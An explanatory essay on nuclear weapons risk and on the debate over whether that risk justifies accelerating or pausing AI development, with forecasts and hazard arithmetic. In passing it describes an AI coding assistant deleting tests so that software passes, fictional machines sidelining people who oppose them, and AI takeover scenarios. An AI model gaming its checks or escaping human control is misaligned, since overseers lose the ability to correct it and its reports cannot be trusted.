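# Nuclear Risk and the Case For and Against Slowing AI

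## What nuclear danger does the world already live with?

Nuclear risk is the danger that someone will detonate a nuclear weapon, whether on purpose, by accident or because they misread another state's actions. Since 1945 it has mostly concerned strategists and diplomats, but it is now also part of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous want governments and companies to slow its development. Others reply that nuclear weapons already endanger civilisation and that a sufficiently capable AI might help end that danger, so each year of delay is another year of exposure. Judging this reply requires some facts about the weapons and a little arithmetic about how risk accumulates over time.

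### The arsenals and the end of New START

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, where armed forces could use them, in some cases after preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were "deployed", which in the table below means that they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, ready for launch at short notice, and nearly all of these were Russian or American.

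| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

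Russia holds about 45 percent of the usable warheads, the United States 38 percent and China a little over 6 percent. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but a Chinese stockpile of 1,000 warheads in 2030 would still be only about a quarter the size of the Russian or US stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). All these figures are estimates, and some are rough. North Korea, for instance, may have enough fissile material for 90 warheads, but SIPRI's analysts think it has assembled only about 60.

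The world once had far more nuclear warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the reduction since then came in the 1990s. The total still falls slightly each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The usable stockpile rose by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. Most of that rise comes from a new estimate of Russia's holdings, so it is weak evidence of new production.

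Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited the two largest nuclear forces, those of the United States and Russia. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, long-range weapons that could reach the other's homeland) on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The table shows higher numbers mainly because it includes all the weapons kept at bomber bases. The treaty also provided for inspections and data exchanges. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) recounts that these stopped after President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, although both governments still signalled that they would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea,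 but no agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

How much that matters depends on what the two governments do next. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and add perhaps 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months; its land-based missiles would take longer. If both countries loaded their missiles and bombers to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation's analysts think that highly unlikely. The loss of information may matter sooner. Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026) warns that governments less able to see what others are doing could mistake routine military activity for preparation to attack.

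On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without producing any tangible disarmament.

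### How deterrence works, and where it can fail

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, which means trying to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect unbearable retaliation. For the threat to work, enough weapons must survive the attack to carry it out, and the attacker must believe that they will. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them in advance.

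When both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains by shooting first. If one side's second strike is no longer secure, the stronger side might hope to disarm it. The weaker side, knowing this, has a reason to fire in a crisis before it loses its weapons, and the stronger side knows that too. So a purely defensive system can look threatening. A missile shield that could never stop a full first strike might still stop the few missiles the enemy had left after being struck first, which is why Russia has long tied limits on its offensive weapons to limits on American missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the more ambitious versions of Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration plans, cannot coexist with an arrangement in which each side accepts that it is vulnerable.

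A government can also protect its retaliatory force through launch on warning, which costs less than hiding the force. Under this policy, the government plans to launch its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. This keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, whose locations are known, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide, since a missile crosses between continents in about half an hour. The United States and Russia require two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, to detect an attack before they treat it as real. China seems to be building a similar system. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles,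 which made launching slower but left more time to discover a mistake.

Deterrence influences a leader who is deciding whether to start a war, but it has much less effect on one who wrongly believes the other side has already started one. The usual examples are two episodes from the autumn of 1983, a bad year for US-Soviet relations.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing. The alarm was indeed false, because the computer had misread its data.

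Popular accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world probably go too far. The system automatically passed such alarms up the chain of command, and at least three levels of command stood between his post and any decision. It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union would have launched on a warning alone. There is a good case that its forces in 1983 would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so a false alarm would at worst have led to an order to prepare for retaliation. However, a CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified records, describes a Soviet doctrine of launch on warning. Still, an early-warning system reported an attack that did not exist, at a time when Soviet officers had reason to fear a real one.

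The second episode began with Able Archer 83, an exercise from 2 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO held such exercises every year, but this one used new message formats and simulated a rise through the stages of alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force officer who later ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in 1989 that a Soviet air army had responded with an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He asked what might have happened if American forces had raised their own alert as a precaution. They did not, and in 1990 a presidential advisory board commended him for avoiding escalation. The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

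Historians disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise hid an attack and never considered striking first. Project RYaN, the intelligence programme that supposedly convinced them, was then little more than a research project. Miles's evidence is mostly about the political leadership and Perroots's is mostly about air force units in Central Europe, so both could be largely right. Forces in the field could have been on a real alert while leaders in Moscow had no thought of starting a war. Able Archer would then be less of a near miss than its reputation suggests. But war could still have started in the way that worried Perroots, with an exercise prompting an alert, the alert prompting a counter-alert, and each side mistaking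 the other's caution for preparation. In June 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had told a visiting American that war might come "through miscalculation" rather than through evil.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

A danger of this kind has no set date, so people usually describe it with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, roughly one in twenty people who reach the age of 80 die before they turn 81, so the yearly hazard of death at 80 is about 5%.

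Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard rate of some nuclear catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year. The chance of avoiding it for one year is then 0.995, and the chance of avoiding it for 30 years is 0.995^30, or about 0.86. The accumulated risk over 30 years is therefore about 14 percent. In general, with a yearly hazard *h*, the chance that the event happens within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 0.5 percent a year, this chance reaches 39 percent after one century, passes one half after about 138 years, and exceeds 99 percent after ten centuries.

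A constant annual hazard, however small, makes the event almost certain in the long run, because the chance of avoiding it is multiplied every year by a number below one and so shrinks toward zero. This result depends on the hazard staying constant. If it started at 0.5 percent and halved every 20 years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 14 percent, the same as 30 years at the constant rate. Uncertainty about the hazard also changes the long-run risk. If the true figure is equally likely to be 1 percent a year or zero, the average is still 0.5 percent and the risk over 30 years is still about 13 percent, but over a thousand years the risk levels off near 50 percent, because there is an even chance that the hazard is zero. The simple calculation is a fair guide for a few decades, but claims about eventual doom also depend on the assumption that nothing will improve.

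In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as keeping thousands of warheads on alert. A transition risk, sometimes called a step risk, comes from a single event. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, for example, Manhattan Project physicists worked out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They would have faced the same question if they had tested a year later, and the test settled it. Delay adds to a state risk but not to a transition risk as such, and it may reduce a transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

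The AI debate is about the transition to systems more capable than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, so that one system could draft a contract, design a bridge and run a company's accounts. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including physics and military strategy. The worry about building one is largely about alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A programming assistant that is told to make software pass its tests, and instead deletes the tests, has failed at this in a small way. A superintelligence that failed in the same way might be impossible to correct.

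### Three different nuclear risks

"The risk of nuclear war" covers at least three events, each much less likely than the one before. Writers who compare this risk with the risk from AI often treat them as one event.

The broadest category is any use of a nuclear weapon against an enemy, even a single small warhead fired at a ship. Kristensen and Korda count about 25 US submarine warheads with a yield of 8 kilotons and 384 with a yield of 455 kilotons. The next category is a nuclear war that kills millions of people. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, so they belong only in the first category.

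The narrowest category is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid impact that left no survivors would qualify. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe or more, but it wasn't an existential catastrophe because the survivors' descendants recovered. A nuclear war would qualify only if its after-effects, above all the cooling and crop failure of a nuclear winter, permanently prevented recovery.

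These three risks can differ greatly in size, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of any nuclear use is 1 percent a year, one such use in five grows into a war that kills millions, and one such war in a hundred ends in permanent ruin. The yearly risks are then 1 percent, 0.2 percent and 0.002 percent, which accumulate over 30 years to about 26 percent, 6 percent and 0.06 percent. With these numbers, comparing the chance of human extinction from AI with the yearly chance of any nuclear use, rather than of permanent ruin, would overstate the nuclear risk by a factor of 500.

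## How does the argument lead from nuclear danger to faster AI?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Three weeks later, Arturo Macias (2023) argued that the world was in too much danger to wait. His post, *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. He developed several of his claims in the comments, mostly in an exchange with Jackson Wagner, a reader who favoured a pause.

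The essay is informal and does not number its steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear war is a funnel. Financial, ecological and political crises that could not destroy civilisation by themselves make war more likely, and a war can turn nuclear.
2. If the risk of nuclear war does not fall over time, the war will come sooner or later.
3. There are two ways out: "organic stabilisation", in which trade, education and open societies gradually make war less likely, or a technological rescue.
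4. Organic stabilisation has proved too fragile to rely on.
5. AGI is the most promising technological rescue.
6. Therefore the prudent course is to develop AI as fast as possible.

Even if AGI is the best way to escape nuclear danger, hurrying is justified only if it adds less danger from AI than it removes from nuclear weapons. Macias grants that the risks of AGI are serious but never estimates them in the essay. His follow-up, *World and Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews some of the standard literature on AI risk and concludes that a pause is not advisable.

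### From a lesser crisis to a nuclear war

Macias uses the term "funnel" for the way nuclear weapons can turn other crises into far worse disasters. Suppose a debt crisis ruins savers in a nuclear-armed state and brings down its government. A nationalist successor who picks a fight with a neighbour could start a nuclear war, whereas without nuclear weapons the damage might end with the government's fall or, at worst, a conventional war.

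The idea is plausible, but it makes it easy to count the same danger twice. A forecaster who puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.5 percent a year has already included the wars that would begin with a financial crash. The funnel gives a reason to doubt that the hazard will fall while other problems get worse. It also implies that ordinary work on debt, climate or border disputes reduces nuclear risk, which is less helpful to Macias's argument.

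Macias states that war will come "sooner or later" if the risk does not fall. This follows from basic probability, because a constant risk accumulates over time. His argument therefore depends mostly on his reasons for thinking that the risk won't fall by itself.

He also uses "existential" loosely. When Wagner and others objected that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, he agreed that even a full exchange between NATO and Russia, followed by the worst nuclear winter, would not kill everybody. He fears the society that would follow, which he expects to consist of military aristocracies, totalitarian states like North Korea and large regions of anarchy, caught in a cycle of repeated nuclear wars. That would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never escaped it.

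### Why Macias distrusts gradual progress

Macias takes the peaceful exit seriously. In an industrial economy, wealth comes mainly from skills and technology, so conquering land brings less wealth than it did when land was the main source. He also thinks that richer societies are less violent, that trade gives states a stake in one another's prosperity, and that ties between national elites make it harder for them to treat each other as enemies. He saw these trends advancing from 1991 to the mid-2010s, as economies converged and the leaders of the great powers seemed to share power instead of concentrating it in one person.

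Then, in his account, it reversed within ten years. Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule, Vladimir Putin turned from an authoritarian moderniser into a warmonger, and North Korea built an arsenal. Macias concludes that human institutions make mistakes too often for a world with nuclear weapons. Autocracies worry him most because they can last a long time and their elites lack the ties with foreigners that have kept democracies at peace with one another.

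Events since 2023, including the end of New START, have done little to refute Macias's view that peaceful progress is fragile. But some of that progress has lasted, and the world now has less than a fifth of the warheads it had in 1986. Part of that reduction came through treaties, which don't fit well into a choice between slow social change and a technological rescue. Governments that deeply distrusted each other negotiated limits and let inspectors check them. Macias mentions "institutional innovation" among the peaceful measures but says little about arms control, so his case that there are only two ways out of nuclear danger is weaker than his case that social change is unreliable.

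He also concedes that the peaceful path is "not totally impracticable", and that each day humanity survives by makeshift means is another day to find a lasting solution. Someone who wants to slow AI could make the same argument.

### An impartial adviser, or a governor

People who worry about AI alignment usually ask whether an AI's goals will match those of its makers. Macias applies the word "alignment" to people as well, and thinks that aligning human groups with one another is the harder problem. The leaders of two rival states may understand each other's goals and still prepare for war, because those goals conflict and no higher authority can enforce a bargain. Humanity has never solved this problem, despite working on it throughout history, and since 1945 nuclear weapons have made failure potentially catastrophic.

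The argument compares human conflict, which has a long record, with the risk from AGI, which has almost none. That record is terrible, but it includes eight decades without a nuclear war between nuclear powers. Deterrence has worked as well as it has partly because leaders on both sides are human and want to live, which nobody can assume of an AI. The two problems also overlap, since some group of people has to build the AGI and choose its goals.

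Macias expects an AGI to help because it could design better political and social arrangements than any that people have thought of, and predict their effects far more accurately. He argues that because it would not be human, it would have no nation or faction to favour, which would give it great political legitimacy. He expects countries that followed its advice to do so well that others would have to follow it too. He compares this with an Isaac Asimov story, usually titled "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines manage the world economy so well that the old ideological quarrels no longer matter. The story also illustrates a danger that he understates, since the machines quietly sideline the people who oppose them and nobody can stop them.

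The essay shifts between treating AGI as an adviser and as a governor. As an adviser, it would propose solutions that presidents and generals could ignore. The essay's opening also says that AGI could replace human political systems. In that role it could stop a war, but only if people had handed over control and its goals were sound. Giving it more power would let it do more about nuclear war, but also more harm if its alignment had failed. An argument that counted the benefits of a governor but only the risks of an adviser would be much too favourable.

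It is also unclear how the AGI would influence hostile states. When Wagner suggested better human institutions as a way out, Macias asked how anyone would export an ideal republic from Switzerland to Russia, China and North Korea, against "entrenched and ruthless political elites". That is a good question, and it also applies to Macias's own proposal. He would presumably answer that an AGI gives the countries that use it a decisive advantage, but a rival that expected this might use force to prevent it.

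Removing the weapons might not be enough either. The May 2026 Quillette essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* also makes a case for building superintelligence, but it credits nuclear weapons with preventing another world war since 1945. It estimates that a non-nuclear Third World War might kill more than 90 million people. If it is right, an AGI that got rid of the arsenals would also have to address conflicts between states.

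Macias also lists technologies other than AGI that would reduce the danger, and thinks AI could speed up their development even if nobody builds an AGI. Small nuclear power plants and decentralised manufacturing would leave fewer concentrated targets. Artificial food could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. Cheap rockets might make a missile shield workable, though such a shield could also weaken deterrence. The food and the power plants carry no comparable danger, and people could pursue both without racing to build an AGI.

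In 2023 he seriously doubted that AGI was close. He wrote that cars could not yet drive themselves in big cities and that the most impressive robots were not yet used in civilian life or on the battlefield. That doubt is out of date, because chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since signed a statement that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

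If AGI is near, speeding up its development does less to reduce nuclear risk. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in two years. Even if developers could build it tomorrow and it ended nuclear risk at once, the world would avoid only two years of exposure, which is a total risk of about 1 percent if the annual risk is 0.5 percent. Acceleration could have avoided far more exposure when AGI seemed decades away. A long slowdown, however, would still add a year of exposure for each year of delay.

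### The silent galaxy

Macias's second reason for fearing nuclear war more than AI comes from astronomy. The galaxy is old and has billions of planets, so one might expect some civilisation to have spread across it by now, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

One possible answer is that technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Macias points out that nuclear war would explain the silence, because a ruined civilisation sends out no ships or signals. A hostile AI would not, because it would outlast the makers it destroyed and could still expand, perhaps faster than they would have. He calls nuclear war an "alien killer" and AI only an "alien replacer". Since the galaxy looks empty, he infers that nuclear war is a substantially greater risk than AI.

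Wagner replied that people would not see such replacers coming. Suppose an AI civilisation 1,000 light years away begins to expand towards Earth at 90 percent of the speed of light. The light from its first moves takes 1,000 years to arrive and its ships take about 1,111 years, so astronomers on Earth have about 111 years of warning. At 99 percent, they have about ten. In general, the expansion of a civilisation travelling at speed *v* is visible for only a fraction 1 − *v*/*c* of the time it takes to arrive, where *c* is the speed of light.

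Macias could answer that if replacers were common, some would have set out millions of years ago and would already be here. But then there would probably be no people here to notice. Anyone who can still look at the sky lives somewhere the replacers have not reached, and if replacers travel fast, that sky will usually look quiet. Wagner cited the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby aliens", which develops this idea. The reply depends on speed, because at a tenth of the speed of light the same civilisation would be visible for 9,000 years before it arrived. A quiet sky is therefore evidence against slow replacers nearby, but we can infer little from it about fast ones.

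The argument has other weak points. Life may be rare, in which case the silence is not evidence of either danger. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI could be the "great filter", a barrier that stops most life from becoming a spacefaring civilisation. This contradicts Macias's assumption that an AI would outlast its makers and expand.

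To explain the galaxy's silence, nuclear war would also have to stop nearly every civilisation permanently, because even a few that recovered and spread would be detectable. That is hard to reconcile with Macias's view that a full nuclear exchange would leave survivors, unless those survivors almost never escape the repeated wars he expects.

The word "replacer" may also make AI sound less dangerous than it is. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* draws a similar distinction, calling an AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement" because some kind of intelligence from Earth would still spread through space. But it adds that this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive. The difference between a killer and a replacer might matter to an observer on a distant planet, but for humanity, extinction is an existential catastrophe either way.

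### Gambling for resurrection

Macias concludes that humanity is already on the brink of destruction and so should "recklessly gamble for resurrection". The phrase comes from economics, where it describes a failing bank taking wild risks in the hope of recovering.

Suppose a bank has $95 million in assets and owes its depositors $100 million. If it closes today, its shareholders get nothing. Its managers could make an investment with a one-in-ten chance of gaining $20 million and a nine-in-ten chance of losing $30 million. On average, this loses $25 million. But if it succeeds, the bank has $115 million and the shareholders keep $15 million. If it fails, the shareholders get nothing, as they would have anyway, and the depositors, or whoever insures them, bear the extra loss.

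The gamble makes sense for the shareholders because they have nothing left to lose and the depositors bear any further losses. Humanity can't pass its losses to anyone else, so the gamble is worth taking only if it improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Whether it does depends heavily on how low that chance is now. If survival without AGI were nearly hopeless, even a risky AGI would be an improvement. But a 0.5 percent annual risk of catastrophe still leaves about an 86 percent chance of getting through 30 years, which is alarming but far from hopeless.

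A failing bank must also place its bet before the regulator shuts it down, whereas humanity may be able to make the same bet ten years later, with better odds if alignment research has gone well. Humanity loses that option only if something else goes badly wrong first.

Real banks seem to gamble less than the theory predicts. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) studied distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, which each included a financial crisis. They found that these banks generally cut their risk, for example by slowing loan growth, issuing new shares and reducing dividends. Regulators may have caused much of this caution, and humanity's situation differs from a bank's, but the finding is still a mild reason not to treat a reckless bet as the natural response to distress.

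Political scientists have applied the same idea to war. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) examines how citizens can get leaders to follow their wishes when the leaders know much more about a foreign intervention. A president who expects to lose office over a failing war may keep fighting on the small chance of victory, while others bear the consequences. In practice, a few companies and governments would decide how fast to build AGI, and most of the people exposed to the result would have no say, though Macias writes as if humanity would be gambling with its own future.

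### Wagner's extra decade

Wagner agreed with much of the argument. He thought the danger of nuclear war was real, doubted that present institutions could handle it for long, and hoped that a well-aligned superintelligence would one day end it. He also opposed an indefinite pause, because he expected that eventually there would be a nuclear war or someone would secretly build a dangerous AI.

Wagner disagreed about the order of events. Under Macias's essay, he proposed a pause of a few years, during which the United States and its allies would set up an alignment project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes and write rules to restrain the race between companies. They would then spend about a decade on alignment while developing more capable AI more slowly and centrally. He said he would happily accept an extra decade of nuclear risk in exchange.

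Wagner took 0.5 percent as a possible annual chance of nuclear war, which gave about 15 percent by 2053, and said it was unclear whether this was greater than the risk of an AI catastrophe over the same period. At that rate, the chance of nuclear war during a ten-year delay to AI is about 4.9 percent. If every such war were as bad as extinction, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 4.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. If only one war in a hundred led to permanent ruin, a reduction of about 0.05 points would be enough. Wagner leaned towards the second view. He wrote that even if the two dangers were equally likely to kill him, he would not want to trade the nuclear risk for the AI risk, since civilisation could probably recover from a nuclear war and might well not survive a hostile superintelligence.

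The proposal also depends on optimistic forecasts. Wagner expected the West to remain ahead of China after a decade of restraint, but gave little evidence for this. If China caught up, or if alignment took fifty years, the trade would look much worse.

Macias had asked anyone who wants to ban AGI to at least propose another way out of the nuclear age. That is a fair demand of someone who wants a permanent ban, because they would be giving up one possible way out. It has less force against Wagner, who wanted to use AGI for the same purpose, but later. The lack of an alternative also doesn't make a dangerous remedy safe. A patient with a slow illness and no known cure can still reasonably refuse an operation that might kill them at once.

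As a tentative alternative, Wagner suggested that Western countries could experiment with better institutions, such as governments that rely partly on prediction markets (where people bet on future events), and put pressure on their rivals by outperforming them. He noted that competition had already pushed Russia and China away from central planning. But he admitted that democracy's advantages over autocracy seemed less overwhelming, and that autocrats have more reason to resist political reform than economic reform.

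### Facts, forecasts and values in the argument

Some of these claims concern the past and some the future, and others depend on what a person cares about.

| Claim | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser crises feed into nuclear war | Empirical | How past nuclear crises began |
| The yearly risk of nuclear war will stay high | Forecast | Past near misses, expert estimates, the future of arms control |
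| A nuclear war would ruin humanity's prospects for good | Forecast | Climate and crop models, evidence on how societies recover |
| Gradual progress has proved fragile | Empirical | Trade, alliances, arsenals and treaties since 1991 |
| No third exit exists | Forecast | Whether rivals can agree on limits and check them |
| AGI would reduce nuclear danger | Forecast | How AI affects deterrence, whether rivals would trust it |
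| Hurrying adds less AI risk than it removes nuclear risk | Forecast | Progress in alignment, the size of both risks |
| The gamble is worth taking | Value judgement | How much weight to give present lives, future generations and the consent of those at risk |

Better evidence would not settle the last of these, because it depends on what people value. Those who care mainly about people alive today will see a nuclear war that kills billions as almost as bad as extinction, even if civilisation recovers within a few centuries. Those focused on the long future will see it as far less bad than extinction and worry more about irreversible mistakes. Macias also says in the comments that the Western democracies of 2023 are "the best version" of humanity to develop AGI. Many people outside those democracies, including some who control nuclear weapons, would disagree.

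## How likely is a large nuclear war?

Wagner assumed a figure of 0.5 percent a year, which nobody can check against past nuclear wars. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, complained that estimates of the likelihood rest largely on intuition and "span the spectrum from zero to certainty". Estimates vary less when everyone answers the same question.

### The 2024 survey

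The largest survey of nuclear experts on this subject is Williams, Karger and colleagues' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In spring 2024 they surveyed 110 experts, each with at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. They also surveyed 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the probability that by 2045 incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

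Ten million is only about one person in 800, so a war could meet this definition without endangering civilisation.

| Group | People | Median forecast by 2045 | Middle half of forecasts | Median as a yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | 0.50% |

The last column converts each total probability into a yearly one by inverting the formula for accumulated risk. Spring 2024 to 2045 is about 21 years, so a total probability *P* implies a constant yearly hazard *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/21). For the median expert this is 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24 percent. The conversion assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which the participants may not have believed. Wagner's 0.5 percent matches the public's median but is twice the median expert's figure and ten times the median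 superforecaster's.

Experts disagreed with one another even more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. The middle half of their forecasts runs from about 0.05 to 0.97 percent a year, a twentyfold range. Williams and colleagues used medians because a few extreme answers have little effect on them. An average would instead give every expert's opinion equal weight, and the quartiles alone imply that it was above 6 percent.

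Participants thought a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely source of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. If they are right, even a complete settlement between the United States and Russia would leave most of the danger. The more worried participants cited wars and tensions involving nuclear powers, new military technology and the decay of arms control, while the less worried cited the long record of deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Some also doubted that a war would kill 10 million people, since that would probably take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

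According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an article drawn from the survey, which Alexander Sorg presented at Harvard in October 2025, gives the same two medians.

The participants answered while New START was still in force. Its end should push their estimates up, but perhaps not by much, because few of them expected a replacement. Among the 25 experts who considered a successor treaty, the median estimates were a 20 percent chance of one and a one-fifth reduction in risk if it happened. Someone with those views and an overall forecast of 5 percent would put the risk at 4 percent with a successor and 5.25 percent without one. Numerical forecasts made since the treaty expired are scarce. In his September 2026 slides, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) warned that even a one-in-a-thousand annual chance adds up over the long term. He meant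 the figure as an illustration, but it falls between the two groups' medians.

### The 2022 tournament

Two years before the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers made forecasts, argued in teams and tried to change each other's minds. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes two thresholds short of extinction. One was a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event. The median superforecaster gave this a 4 percent chance by 2030 and the median nuclear expert 4.5 percent, though only four nuclear experts answered. Both figures are roughly half a percent a year.

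The other, far higher threshold was nuclear weapons killing more than 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. Superforecasters gave this a 4 percent chance by 2100 and nuclear experts gave it 8 percent, or about 0.05 and 0.1 percent a year.

The median superforecaster put the yearly risk at about 0.05 percent both in these forecasts and in the 2024 survey, even though killing 800 million people is much harder than killing 10 million. The groups were not identical, and forecasters may have been more frightened in 2022, the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People may also fail to lower a small probability enough when the event becomes more extreme, and under either explanation a twofold difference between such estimates means little.

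In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of professional forecasters estimated in 2022 that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year was 0.35 percent, which they thought was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

### Eight decades without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a run of 81 years. If the hazard of a large nuclear war had been constant throughout, the chance of getting through all those years without one would be (1 − *h*)^81:

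| Yearly hazard | Chance of 81 years without a large nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 4% | 4% |

The long peace is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 4 percent. It is much weaker evidence for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 percent over the public's 0.5 percent, because 81 years without nuclear war are only about 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate.

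Statisticians use the "rule of three" to limit the estimated hazard of an event that has never happened. After *n* trials without the event, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence, which here is 3.7 percent a year. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single best guess of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1.2 percent. That rule starts by treating every hazard from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. Another standard starting point, with more weight near zero, gives about 0.6 percent. The historical record therefore gives a rough upper limit but no lower limit, and the best guess depends on what one believed beforehand.

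The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about which past events to count. Most said there had been no nuclear catastrophes as the tournament defined them. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and found one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate events. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

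The simple calculation also treats each year as an independent trial, though most of the danger probably comes in a few crises. Bunn cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, that crisis carried as much risk as 81 years at 0.5 percent. Bunn also lists the Berlin crisis of 1961, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. If only these four episodes carried serious risk, there have been four trials instead of 81. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would have had a one-in-sixteen chance of getting through all four without one.

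Near misses add some information, but people interpret them in opposite ways. In Petrov's 1983 false alarm, the satellites failed but the ground radar and the officer on duty did not, so the incident was both frightening and reassuring. Some forecasters in the tournament tried to list the near misses and estimate each one's chance of ending in war. That requires estimating several unknown probabilities instead of one, and governments may still be keeping some incidents secret.

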